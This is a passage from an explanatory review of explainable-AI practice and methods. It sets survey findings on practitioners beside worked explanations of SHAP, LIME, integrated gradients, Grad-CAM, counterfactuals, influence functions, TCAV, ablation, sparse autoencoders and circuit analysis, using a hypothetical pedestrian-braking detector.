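Of the 34, 26 (76.5%) said the method had helped with their goals at least moderately, including 15 who said it had helped significantly. Only one said it had not helped at all.

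Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found what looks like the opposite. Between December 2023 and September 2024, they interviewed 15 people who work on explaining models that process text. Ten were from industry according to the participant list, but nine according to the discussion of the study's limits. Eight of the 15 used SHAP, a family of tools that estimate Shapley values, and seven used LIME. Eleven said their methods were insufficient for their goals.

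The two results are compatible because Moshkovitz and colleagues asked how much a method had helped, while Dhaini and colleagues asked whether it was enough. For example, a developer of a pedestrian detector could say that heat maps had pointed her to a problem with umbrellas, but that she would never rely on them to approve the detector.

The nine people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues set aside make an interesting comparison.

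| | Used post hoc methods (34 people) | Used only interpretable models (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the method because research supports it | 10 (29%) | 6 (67%) |
| Ran a user study | 4 (12%) | 3 (33%) |
| Did not know how to check quality | 15 (44%) | 3 (33%) |
| Struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 (44%) | 3 (33%) |
| Found the method at least moderately helpful | 26 (76%) | 9 (100%) |

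Nine people are too few to support strong conclusions, and they were also more experienced on average. But a third of them had trouble understanding or explaining their results, even though a person can read their models directly. A readable model removes doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, but someone still has to interpret it for a loan officer or a nurse.

### Too many methods, too few definitions?

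Moshkovitz and colleagues think these difficulties all arise because researchers have invented explanation methods before agreeing on what an explanation should achieve and how to tell whether it does.

They identify four gaps. The first is in definitions. LIME, for example, requires its user to decide how far the altered copies may stray from the original input, but nobody has established what that setting means for the explanation, so it is unsurprising that some respondents did not know how to choose parameters. The second gap concerns the properties an explanation should have. Most explanations need *faithfulness*, meaning that they match what the model computes, but that is seldom enough. A heat map may highlight a lump in a mammogram that the radiologist had already found, without showing whether it is dangerous. The third gap is in evaluation, since researchers score explanations on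 measures that they have rarely compared with how well people perform real tasks. The last is in application. Most methods present information without specifying who should act on it or what that person can change. For example, a plant engineer who learns that a model ignores a pressure sensor may have no authority to retrain the model.

As evidence they offer a count of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims:

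- 77% proposed a new method
- 56% claimed to test faithfulness
- 11% gave a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve
- 11% included a study with users

The count has weaknesses. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand, and agreed with 22. The count also records what papers claim without checking whether the claims are true, and it leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. Still, errors of this size would hardly close the gap between 77% and 11%.

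Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that the field is too young for foundations and should throw out broken methods and try new ones. They reply that they want clear goals and tests that any future method would have to meet, rather than theorems about existing methods. Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. They accept that this is sometimes true, but expect solid principles to achieve more in the long run than a series of small adjustments. The survey provides no evidence for or against that prediction.

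The third objection is that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, well ahead of any theory, so explanation methods could do the same. They reply that deep learning researchers could check whether a new image classifier made fewer mistakes than the last one, and so could keep what worked without knowing why it worked. Researchers who work on explanation have no comparable measure and may go on for years without knowing whether their methods are improving. This is the most convincing part of the argument, and it applies directly to the 15 respondents who did not know how to check an explanation.

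The argument explains less well why explanations so rarely change what organisations do. The survey shows that people have trouble fitting explanations into their work, but not that missing definitions cause it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, on explainability and related subjects such as fairness and privacy, and points to more ordinary reasons. Practitioners often lacked training, support from their organisations, or tools suited to their product, and a precise definition of attribution would not give them the time to use it.

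Moshkovitz and colleagues write that practitioners ignore quantitative measures because nobody has shown that those measures matter in real work. That may be right, but their questionnaire did not ask why people skipped the measures, and some respondents may never have heard of them.

### Who answered, and who didn't

Of the 34 "practitioners" in this survey, 24 (70.6%) worked at universities and six (17.6%) in industry. About a tenth gave healthcare or medicine as their research area. The results have no separate category for aviation, railways, cars or industrial plant, so any respondents from those fields are counted under "other fields".

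The percentages are also rough because only 34 people responded. Even in a random sample of this size, the 44.1% who could not check quality would be consistent with about 27% to 61% of the wider population. This sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to reply, which would inflate the 76.5%. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood and misused.

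Self-selection may not always favour the tools, since people with complaints also like to be heard. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, so their sample was at least as self-selected, and most of those 15 were dissatisfied.

On safety-critical work, these studies cover only the five people in Habiba and colleagues' sample who worked on cars, the company with cameras pointed at drivers, and a few respondents in medicine. None of the studies reports a failure rate, an approval or an accident that an explanation changed. The 15 specialists whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed are closer to the subject, and their preference for using explanations in development at least fits what developers elsewhere describe doing. The studies cannot show whether what a developer of a film recommender says about convenience also applies to someone who has to justify a tool to an aviation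 authority.

### Where use departs from want

The clearest difference is in who receives the explanations. In the survey, half of the respondents had meant their explanations for experts in other fields and 29% for people with no expertise, which suggests wider ambitions than Bhatt and colleagues found in 2020. These figures cover only intended audiences. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a team that built SHAP and LIME into a tool for cybersecurity analysts. The tool highlighted the words in a file of program code that had counted for or against a neural network's classification. The analysts, who read code for a living, struggled to understand the highlighting. The team had chosen both methods because they were widely used and ready to install, much as most survey respondents had.

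When Dhaini and colleagues asked developers what makes an explanation useful, faithfulness was one of the main answers, along with simplicity. Yet in the survey ease and popularity guided more choices than research did, and nearly a quarter of respondents never checked whether their explanations were correct. Developers probably do want faithful explanations, but they may never find out whether a tool provides them, whereas they can see at once whether it is easy to install.

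Four of Habiba and colleagues' 14 practitioners described explainability as a legal requirement, compared with three of the 34 survey respondents. The 14 practitioners worked mostly for German companies, which have to follow European rules, while most of the survey respondents worked at universities.

Researchers and users also favour different methods. Attribution was the most widely used method among the survey's respondents (71%), but it was the main subject of only 18% of the 617 papers. More of the papers (31%) were about *concept-based explanations*, which describe a model in terms of patterns that people recognise, such as stripes or wheels. Another 19% were about *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a network. Four of the 34 respondents had used it. Perhaps practitioners will adopt these methods in a few years, as they once adopted SHAP.

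Some of this may be changing. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in studies published before 2022 mostly improvised their explanations, while studies since 2023 describe organisations with explicit goals for explainability, internal audits, and staff whose job includes designing explanations. Their evidence includes research by Habiba and co-authors, in which German practitioners described formal requirements. The 14 interviews only partly support this account. Several practitioners named legal duties or internal standards, but eight of the 14 had no standard practice for meeting them.

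In these studies, "use" means what people say they use. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 relied on interviews, three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. An engineer may tell an interviewer about a heat map that exposed a fault but forget the many others she glanced at and closed.

Monitoring was one of four needs that data scientists described to Bhatt and colleagues, but it now gets little attention. The explanations that organisations had deployed at the time served mainly to check models before they went live, and the 2026 survey does not report monitoring among its goals. Yet monitoring may be the most important of the four needs for a deployer whose vehicles first face winter conditions months after the last test.

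## How do the tools trace a decision to inputs and neurons?

Attribution tools produce similar charts from different calculations, so readers need to know which calculation produced a score of 0.45 to understand what it means. Other methods look for the smallest change that would alter an output, trace an output to training examples, or examine the network's neurons.

A hypothetical braking detector shows how several of these methods work. It combines two cues, a radar echo and a person-like shape in the camera image, into a score between 0 and 1. The car brakes if the score is above 0.50.

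| Cues present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Radar only | 0.40 |
| Shape only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

### Shapley values and SHAP

With both cues present, the score is 0.80 higher than with neither. How much of that gain belongs to the radar depends on the order in which the cues arrive. If the radar comes first, it adds 0.30 and the shape then adds 0.50. If the shape comes first, it adds 0.20 and the radar then adds 0.60. The *Shapley value* of a cue is its average contribution over all possible orders:

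radar: (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45

shape: (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35

The two values add up to the 0.80 gained. For a model with M features, the value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, so the last bracket is how much the score changes when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

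If the radar failed, the score would fall by 0.60, from 0.90 to 0.30, and the car would not brake. An engineer who reads "radar: 0.45" might expect it to fall by only 0.45. Radar alone adds 0.30 to the score, and the other cue alone adds 0.20. A further 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. This is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't show how much the detector depends on having both cues.

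Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They argued for Shapley values by showing that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The total must match the model's output, an absent feature must receive zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

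This result requires a definition of an "absent" feature. A network with 784 inputs needs 784 numbers, so a tool must fill in a value for each missing one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common choices. A tool can insert a fixed reference value, such as zero. It can average the model's output over values taken from other examples, which may create combinations that never occur in reality. Or it can average only over values that are plausible given the features still present, which requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. If radar echoes and person-like shapes usually occur together, this last choice can give credit to a cue that the model ignores. The two averaging methods give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

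The cost is also a problem. With M features there are 2ᴹ sets to try, which for the 46 features of the pneumonia data is about 70 trillion. Exact calculation is NP-hard, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, meaning that no known method stays fast for every model as the number of features grows. *Kernel SHAP*, which works with any model, therefore runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the scores. A set S gets the weight:

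(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

Here C(M, |S|) is the number of different sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014, so the regression gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. Shapley values are easier to compute for some models, such as linear models with independent features, where a feature's Shapley value is its weight in the model multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

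### LIME

LIME tries to match the network only near one particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it works on an image. LIME divides the image into "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and looks for the simple model g that minimises:

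Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the network's output for it, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches remain. Ω penalises complicated models, for instance by limiting them to ten patches. The weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and σ controls how quickly.

In the braking detector, these weights change how much credit each cue gets. Suppose the unaltered input has a weight of 1, each copy with one cue missing has a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both missing has a weight of 1/4. The best linear fit then gives the radar 0.50 and the shape 0.40, compared with Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.35. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because LIME gives more weight to results near the actual input, where losing either cue lowers the detector's output the most. Lundberg and Lee object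 that LIME's usual weights are rules of thumb, and show that the same regression would produce Shapley values with different weights.

The fitted model also gives a score of about −0.03 when both cues are missing, but a probability can't be negative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes when discussing LIME that a linear model can produce any number. One remedy is to fit the network's *logit*, the raw number that it converts into a probability. The coefficients then describe changes in the logit, which are harder to relate to the final decision.

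LIME's running time depends mainly on how long the model takes to run. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction by the Inception image network took about ten minutes. Hardware has improved since, but a tool that runs the model thousands of times is still poorly suited to a car that must brake within a fraction of a second.

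Even so, a LIME explanation can quickly reveal a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test posts. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most important words. These come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. But LIME can only measure the effect of the pieces it removes. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason, because the tone covers the whole image.

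### Integrated gradients

Developers who can access a network's internals can avoid many of these runs by using its *gradient*, which measures how quickly the output would change with a very small change in each input feature. A single backward pass through the network calculates this for every pixel.

A gradient by itself can be misleading. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a signal strengthens from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1 however strong the signal becomes. At a strength of 2 the gradient is zero, although the signal is responsible for the whole score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients along a path. They start from a *baseline*, an input with no signal, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input:

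IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In this formula x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line between them. In practice a program brightens the image from black in small steps, calculates the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by each pixel's total change. The attributions must add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs, so developers can check the calculation by summing them. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to bring the sum within 5% of that difference. A Shapley calculation on a 100 × 100 image would need 10,000 runs of the network for a single ordering of the pixels.

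The braking score can be written as 0.10 + 0.30r + 0.20s + 0.30rs, where r and s are the strengths of the radar and shape cues, from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients then assign 0.45 to radar and 0.35 to shape, the same as the Shapley values. But the two methods can differ. If a score equals the weaker of two signals with strengths 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign the entire score to the weaker signal, because only that signal limits the score along the path, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between these answers is "somewhat subjective".

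The baseline also affects the result. The formula multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a pedestrian's black coat would therefore receive no attribution, even if the detector relied on it. A developer who suspects this can repeat the calculation with a noisy or blurred image as the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues found a design flaw in a network that predicts how molecules behave by applying integrated gradients to it. Several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) examines the extension of the method to neurons inside a network.

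### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Scores for single pixels often look like scattered dots. Grad-CAM produces a smoother heatmap from a late layer of an image network. Many image networks are *convolutional*, meaning that they apply the same small detectors at every position in the image. The responses of one such detector form a grid, or *feature map*. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these maps in two steps:

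αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y / ∂Aₖ

heatmap = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aₖ )

Aₖ is the k-th feature map, y is the score for the class in question, and αₖ measures how strongly that map affects the score. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only evidence for the class remains. Suppose one map responds to legs, with a weight of 0.5, and another responds to tree trunks, with a weight of −0.2. Where the maps have values of 0.8 and 0.5, the heatmap value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. Where they have values of 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted sum is −0.13, so ReLU sets the heatmap value to zero.

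Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, its heatmap is a 14 × 14 grid. An older method, which covers the image patch by patch and records how much the score falls, gives similar maps but would need 196 runs for a grid that size. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of Grad-CAM's heatmap corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels, which might contain an entire distant pedestrian. The map shows roughly where the evidence is, but not whether the network responded to legs, clothing or a shadow.

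All of these scores depend on choices, such as a reference value, a path or a way of altering the input. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a checklist of ten items to report with every result. They also warn that most attributions do not describe causes in the world. For example, a negative score for asthma in the pneumonia model would not mean that asthma protects patients. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) regard such scores as a first step towards understanding a model's reasoning.

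### The smallest change that alters the output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes explaining a decision by finding the input closest to the original that gives a different output. For a model f and an original input x, this is the input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while f(x′) has the desired value.

A safety engineer might want to know how much the braking detector's cues could weaken before the car failed to brake. The score drops to 0.50 if the radar cue r alone falls from 1 to 0.33, or if the shape cue s alone falls to 0.20. If both weaken equally, each only has to fall to about 0.59.

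Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the engineer measures them. If the engineer adds up the changes to each feature, the radar-only change is the smallest, at 0.67 compared with 0.80 and 0.82. By straight-line distance, the equal change is the smallest, at 0.58. The choice is harder when the features have different units. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that their scales rarely correspond in any meaningful way. For example, nobody can say in general whether ten metres of distance is a larger change than a 5% loss of brightness.

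Programs can search for counterfactuals efficiently by following the network's gradient. The same search produces *adversarial perturbations*, tiny changes to an image that change the network's label. These changes are often almost invisible and spread over many pixels, so they meet the definition of a counterfactual but don't explain anything to a person. A useful counterfactual also has to be something that could happen, like rain or a darker coat. Realistic counterfactuals are difficult to find, and Bhatt and colleagues found that many existing techniques use crude approximations or return the nearest training example with the other label.

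A single counterfactual also shows only part of what the output depends on. If darkening a cyclist's coat makes the detector miss her, the detector's output depends on the coat. But if the search returns a change in the background instead, the output may still depend on the coat. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* therefore recommends offering several different counterfactuals.

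### Influential training examples

The tools described so far explain the output of a trained network, but a developer may also want to know which training examples led to that output. If a detector missed a man under an umbrella, the cause might be a few training photographs in which someone labelled people with umbrellas as "no person".

The direct test is to remove one example, train the network again, and see whether the output changes. With 100,000 examples that would take 100,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining:

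influence(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is, and ∇L(z) describes how the loss on training example z changes as the network's weights change. H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying the three parts estimates how much the loss on the test case would change if z counted slightly more in training. Dividing by the number of training examples and reversing the sign estimates the effect of removing z.

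Papers use different sign conventions for these scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which studies text models, a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without that training example.

The Hessian would have about 169 million entries for the digit network's 13,002 weights and biases, and 100 trillion for a network with ten million. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by calculating only its effect on a given list of numbers. For each training example, this takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. To check their estimates, they trained a simple model on 55,000 handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential images in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

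The theory assumes that training ends at a single best solution, which was true of that model but generally isn't true of neural networks. Koh and Liang report that the estimates remained informative for a convolutional network, which is weaker than claiming a close match.

Influential training examples are not always the ones that look most like the test case. When Koh and Liang trained a model to separate 1s from 7s, they found that a training image of a 7, which a search for similar images would have missed, made the model less likely to label another 7 correctly.

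### What a neuron or a layer responds to

A developer who has traced a fault to a particular neuron may want to see what makes that neuron active. *Activation maximisation* constructs an input for this purpose:

x* = the input x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) penalises unnatural images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the image that most activates a neuron in the first hidden layer of the digit network follows directly from its weights, with white pixels where the weights are positive and black pixels where they are negative. For deeper neurons, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image to raise the activation.

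Selvaraju and colleagues point out that such images describe the model in general and not its prediction for a specific input. One image can also miss some of what a neuron responds to. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but the search might produce only a cat. Developers can guard against this by also looking at many real images that strongly activate the neuron.

*Concept vectors* let a developer start from a human idea instead of a neuron. Heatmaps leave it unclear whether a network responded to an object's shape or its texture, and Fresz and colleagues say researchers developed concept-based explanations because of this ambiguity. The best-known method is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018.

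To test whether a pedestrian detector relies on legs, a developer collects images with visible legs and images without. She runs both groups through the network, records the activations of one layer, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate the groups. The concept vector v is the direction in which activations become more "leg-like". For each pedestrian image x, the developer then calculates:

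S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the list of the layer's activations, and h is the part of the network from that layer to the output. A positive S means a small step in the direction of "legs" would raise the pedestrian score. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive S, so 180 out of 200 would give 0.9. The developer repeats the process with random images in place of the leg images, because some vectors produce high scores by chance.

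TCAV needs only a modest amount of computing, but someone has to think of the concept and collect the images. A good concept vector is not enough to show that the network uses the concept. A classifier trained on a layer's activations, called a *probe*, shows only that the layer contains the information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on internal features, places this kind of evidence near the bottom of a scale of claims about a feature. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring what happens to the output.

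### Ablation and patching

The simplest change is *ablation*, which means removing a neuron's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. Suppose the last layer of a pedestrian detector has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and the detector reports a pedestrian when this logit is positive:

logit = 2.0h₁ − 1.0h₂ + 0.1

For one image, h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0.5. The logit is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, a probability of about 77%. If the developer sets h₁ to zero, the logit becomes −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 and the probability falls to about 40%. The decision changes, so the detection depended on h₁ for this image. Setting h₂ to zero instead raises the logit to 1.7.

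As with Shapley values, the result depends on what replaces the missing part. Suppose h₁ averages 0.6 over ordinary images and is rarely zero. If the developer substitutes the average, the logit is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the detector still reports a pedestrian. Setting h₁ to zero may test the network in a condition that never arises in use.

*Patching* avoids this by copying an activation from another real input. Suppose a photograph of the same street without the pedestrian gives h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = 0.6, so that the logit is −0.3. The developer runs the network on this photograph but replaces h₁ with 0.8, its value in the photograph with the pedestrian. The logit rises to 1.1, and the detector wrongly reports a pedestrian. Copying h₂ instead raises the logit only to −0.2. For this pair of images, h₁ therefore accounts for most of the difference in the logit.

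Each test takes one run of the network, or less if the program reuses the earlier layers. The digit network has 32 hidden neurons, so testing each one takes 32 runs. But if two neurons carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect because the other still supplies it. Testing every pair takes 496 runs, and testing every possible combination takes more than four billion. Developers therefore need some idea of which neurons to test together before they start.

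### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The effect of ablating a neuron is hard to interpret if the neuron responds to both cats and cars. The most widely discussed explanation for such neurons is *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions (roughly, neurons). If every feature affects at least one neuron, some neurons must then respond to several features.

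It may seem that this would confuse the network constantly. An extreme example with a single internal number h shows why it usually doesn't. Suppose the network stores two features in it:

h = car − cat

Later layers can recover the car feature as ReLU(h) and the cat feature as ReLU(−h). If the image contains a car and no cat, h is 1, and the two formulas correctly give 1 and 0. If it contains a cat and no car, h is −1, and they correctly give 0 and 1. The method fails only when both are present, because h is then 0 and both formulas give 0. If cars and cats each appear independently in 1% of images, the network makes this mistake in one image in 10,000, in exchange for using half the space.

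Sharing therefore works best when features are *sparse*, that is, when each input contains only a few of the many possible features. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyzes a one-layer model mathematically to establish how much superposition helps in this case. The nonlinear step is also essential, because a purely linear rule that outputs "car" when h is positive must output a negative amount of car whenever there is a cat. Shi and colleagues show that in such an example every linear rule leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, while the error with ReLU becomes negligible as the features become sparser.

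The same logic applies to a pedestrian detector, where a rare mistake may matter more than in a photo album. If "person" and "bicycle rack" seldom appear together in the training images, the network could store them in overlapping directions, and the signals would interfere when someone stood beside a rack. No one has shown that this happens in a deployed detector.

Mixed neurons can also occur without superposition. Two neurons could represent two features as h₁ = car + cat and h₂ = car − cat. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that mixed neurons can arise from rotations like this or by accident during training. A developer who finds a neuron that responds to both cats and cars therefore cannot conclude that the network had too few neurons to represent each feature separately.

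### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

In either case, the natural units to study are the directions formed by combinations of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to find these directions without being told what they are. It is a small additional network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the network they want to explain:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

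The list h holds one layer's activations for one input. The autoencoder converts h into a longer list z, then uses z to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. In the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² penalises differences between the original and rebuilt activations, and λ Σ zᵢ penalises large values in z, which keeps most entries at zero. The autoencoder therefore has to represent each input with a few active entries from a large dictionary. In the cat-and-car example, a perfect solution is z₁ = ReLU(h), z₂ = ReLU(−h) and ĥ = z₁ − z₂, which separates the two features again.

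Real networks have no list of correct features, so after training, researchers look at the inputs that activate each entry most strongly and try to describe what those inputs have in common. If an entry activates for many kinds of wheels and little else, they may call it a wheel feature. They can then ablate the feature by setting its entry to zero, rebuilding h, and running the rest of the original network from there.

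The developer has to choose the length of z and the value of λ. If λ is too small, many entries are active at once and are hard to describe. If λ is too large, the rebuilt activations lose information that the network needs. The autoencoder can be larger than the layer it explains. For 1,000 neurons and a dictionary of 16,000 entries, it has about 32 million weights, and each layer needs its own autoencoder. Gathering activations from many inputs takes further computation.

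Shi and colleagues distinguish four families of methods: sparse autoencoders, probes, methods that imitate part of the network, and methods that split the trained weights into components. Their survey reports useful applications of sparse autoencoders but also many failures. A sparse autoencoder can score well on common tests even if the features it finds don't match those the network uses. A feature label such as "wheel" is best treated as a hypothesis to test by ablation.

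### From features to circuits

Researchers also look for *circuits*, groups of connected features that together carry out a recognisable task, because separate features don't explain how a network reaches a decision. A simple example is InceptionV1's car neuron and the window and wheel detectors that feed it.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network but not the calculation between two places. A *transcoder* imitates the calculation. It receives the same input as a layer of the original network, converts it into a long, sparse list of features, and uses that list to predict the layer's output. When one transcoder's features feed the next, the contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j is:

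contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the direction in which feature i changes the layer's output, and eⱼ is the direction that activates feature j. The product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can calculate it once and use it for every input.

Suppose a window feature has an activation of 0.9 and a connection weight of 1.5 to a car feature, while a wheel feature has an activation of 0.6 and a connection weight of 2.0. If the car feature has a bias of −1.0, its activation is 1.35 + 1.20 − 1.0 = 1.55. According to the circuit, the activation would fall to 0.35 without the wheel feature. To draw the whole circuit, researchers work backwards from the output through the largest contributions and leave out the small ones.

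The drawing describes the transcoders, which only approximate the original network, and it may omit many small contributions that together matter. Researchers therefore have to remove the wheel feature from the original network too, and check whether its output changes as expected from the circuit. A circuit that passes this test for many inputs is more informative than a heatmap, because researchers can use it to predict what the network will do in cases nobody has tried, such as a car whose wheels are hidden by snow. The effort grows quickly with the size of the network and the complexity of the behaviour, and researchers learn little from a circuit for detecting cars about how the same network detects people.

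### Choosing a method

A developer with a network on her own computer can use any of these methods. A deployer who buys a detector as a sealed product may only be able to send it inputs and read its outputs. The main options are then SHAP, LIME and some counterfactual searches, and the deployer has to ask the supplier which training images caused a fault. Anyone who has the weights and can run the network can also calculate its gradients and record its activations, but the supplier may still keep the training data private.

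| Practical question | Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did each sensor or measurement contribute to this score? | Shapley values, estimated with SHAP | Outputs, and sample inputs to stand in for absent features | Many runs; exact values need up to 2ᴹ sets |
| Which words or image patches mattered near this input? | LIME | Outputs | Often thousands of runs |
| Which pixels account for the difference from a blank image? | Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
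| Roughly where in the image is the evidence? | Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations of one convolutional layer | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| What is the smallest change that would stop the car from braking? | Counterfactual search | Outputs; gradients make it faster | Repeated runs, and work to keep the changes realistic |
| Which training examples led to this mistake? | Influence functions | Weights, gradients and training data | Heavy calculation over the training data |
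| What makes this neuron active? | Activation maximisation | Weights or internal gradients | Repeated gradient steps for each neuron |
| Is the detector sensitive to a concept such as legs? | TCAV | Activations, gradients and example images of the concept | Collecting the examples |
| Did the decision depend on this neuron? | Ablation or patching | Weights, or another way to change activations during a run | One run per test, but very many combinations |
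| Which features are mixed together in this layer? | Sparse autoencoder | Weights, or recorded activations, and many inputs | Training an additional network for each layer |
| How do features combine to produce the output? | Circuit analysis, for example with transcoders | Weights, activations and many inputs | Training transcoders, then testing each proposed circuit |

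## How far can the explanations be believed?

Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the network computes, is hard to check because there is usually no correct answer to compare the explanation with. For example, developers use a heatmap because they don't already know which pixels a pedestrian detector relied on. Researchers therefore damage something, such as the network's weights or the input image, and check whether the explanation or the network's output changes as it should if the explanation is faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that no single test of this kind covers everything people mean by faithfulness, and that an explanation method can pass one test and fail another.

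### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network ought to change when what the network has learned is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back, and recalculated the heatmaps after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should not resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels.

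Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. *Guided Backprop*, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. Adebayo and colleagues found these heatmaps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. A developer judging by eye might well trust Guided Backprop because it outlines the object so neatly, even though it does the same for a network that has learned nothing.

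With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and mostly the same pixels had the largest scores, ignoring sign. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. The outline survives because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get large scores whatever the network has learned.

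Other researchers have since adopted these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to networks that locate objects in an image, which is closer to what a car needs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of the image contributes, and reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized.

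Failing such a test is a good reason to reject a method, at least for debugging. Passing is much weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a picture calculated from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change when the weights did.

### Deleting what the map marks

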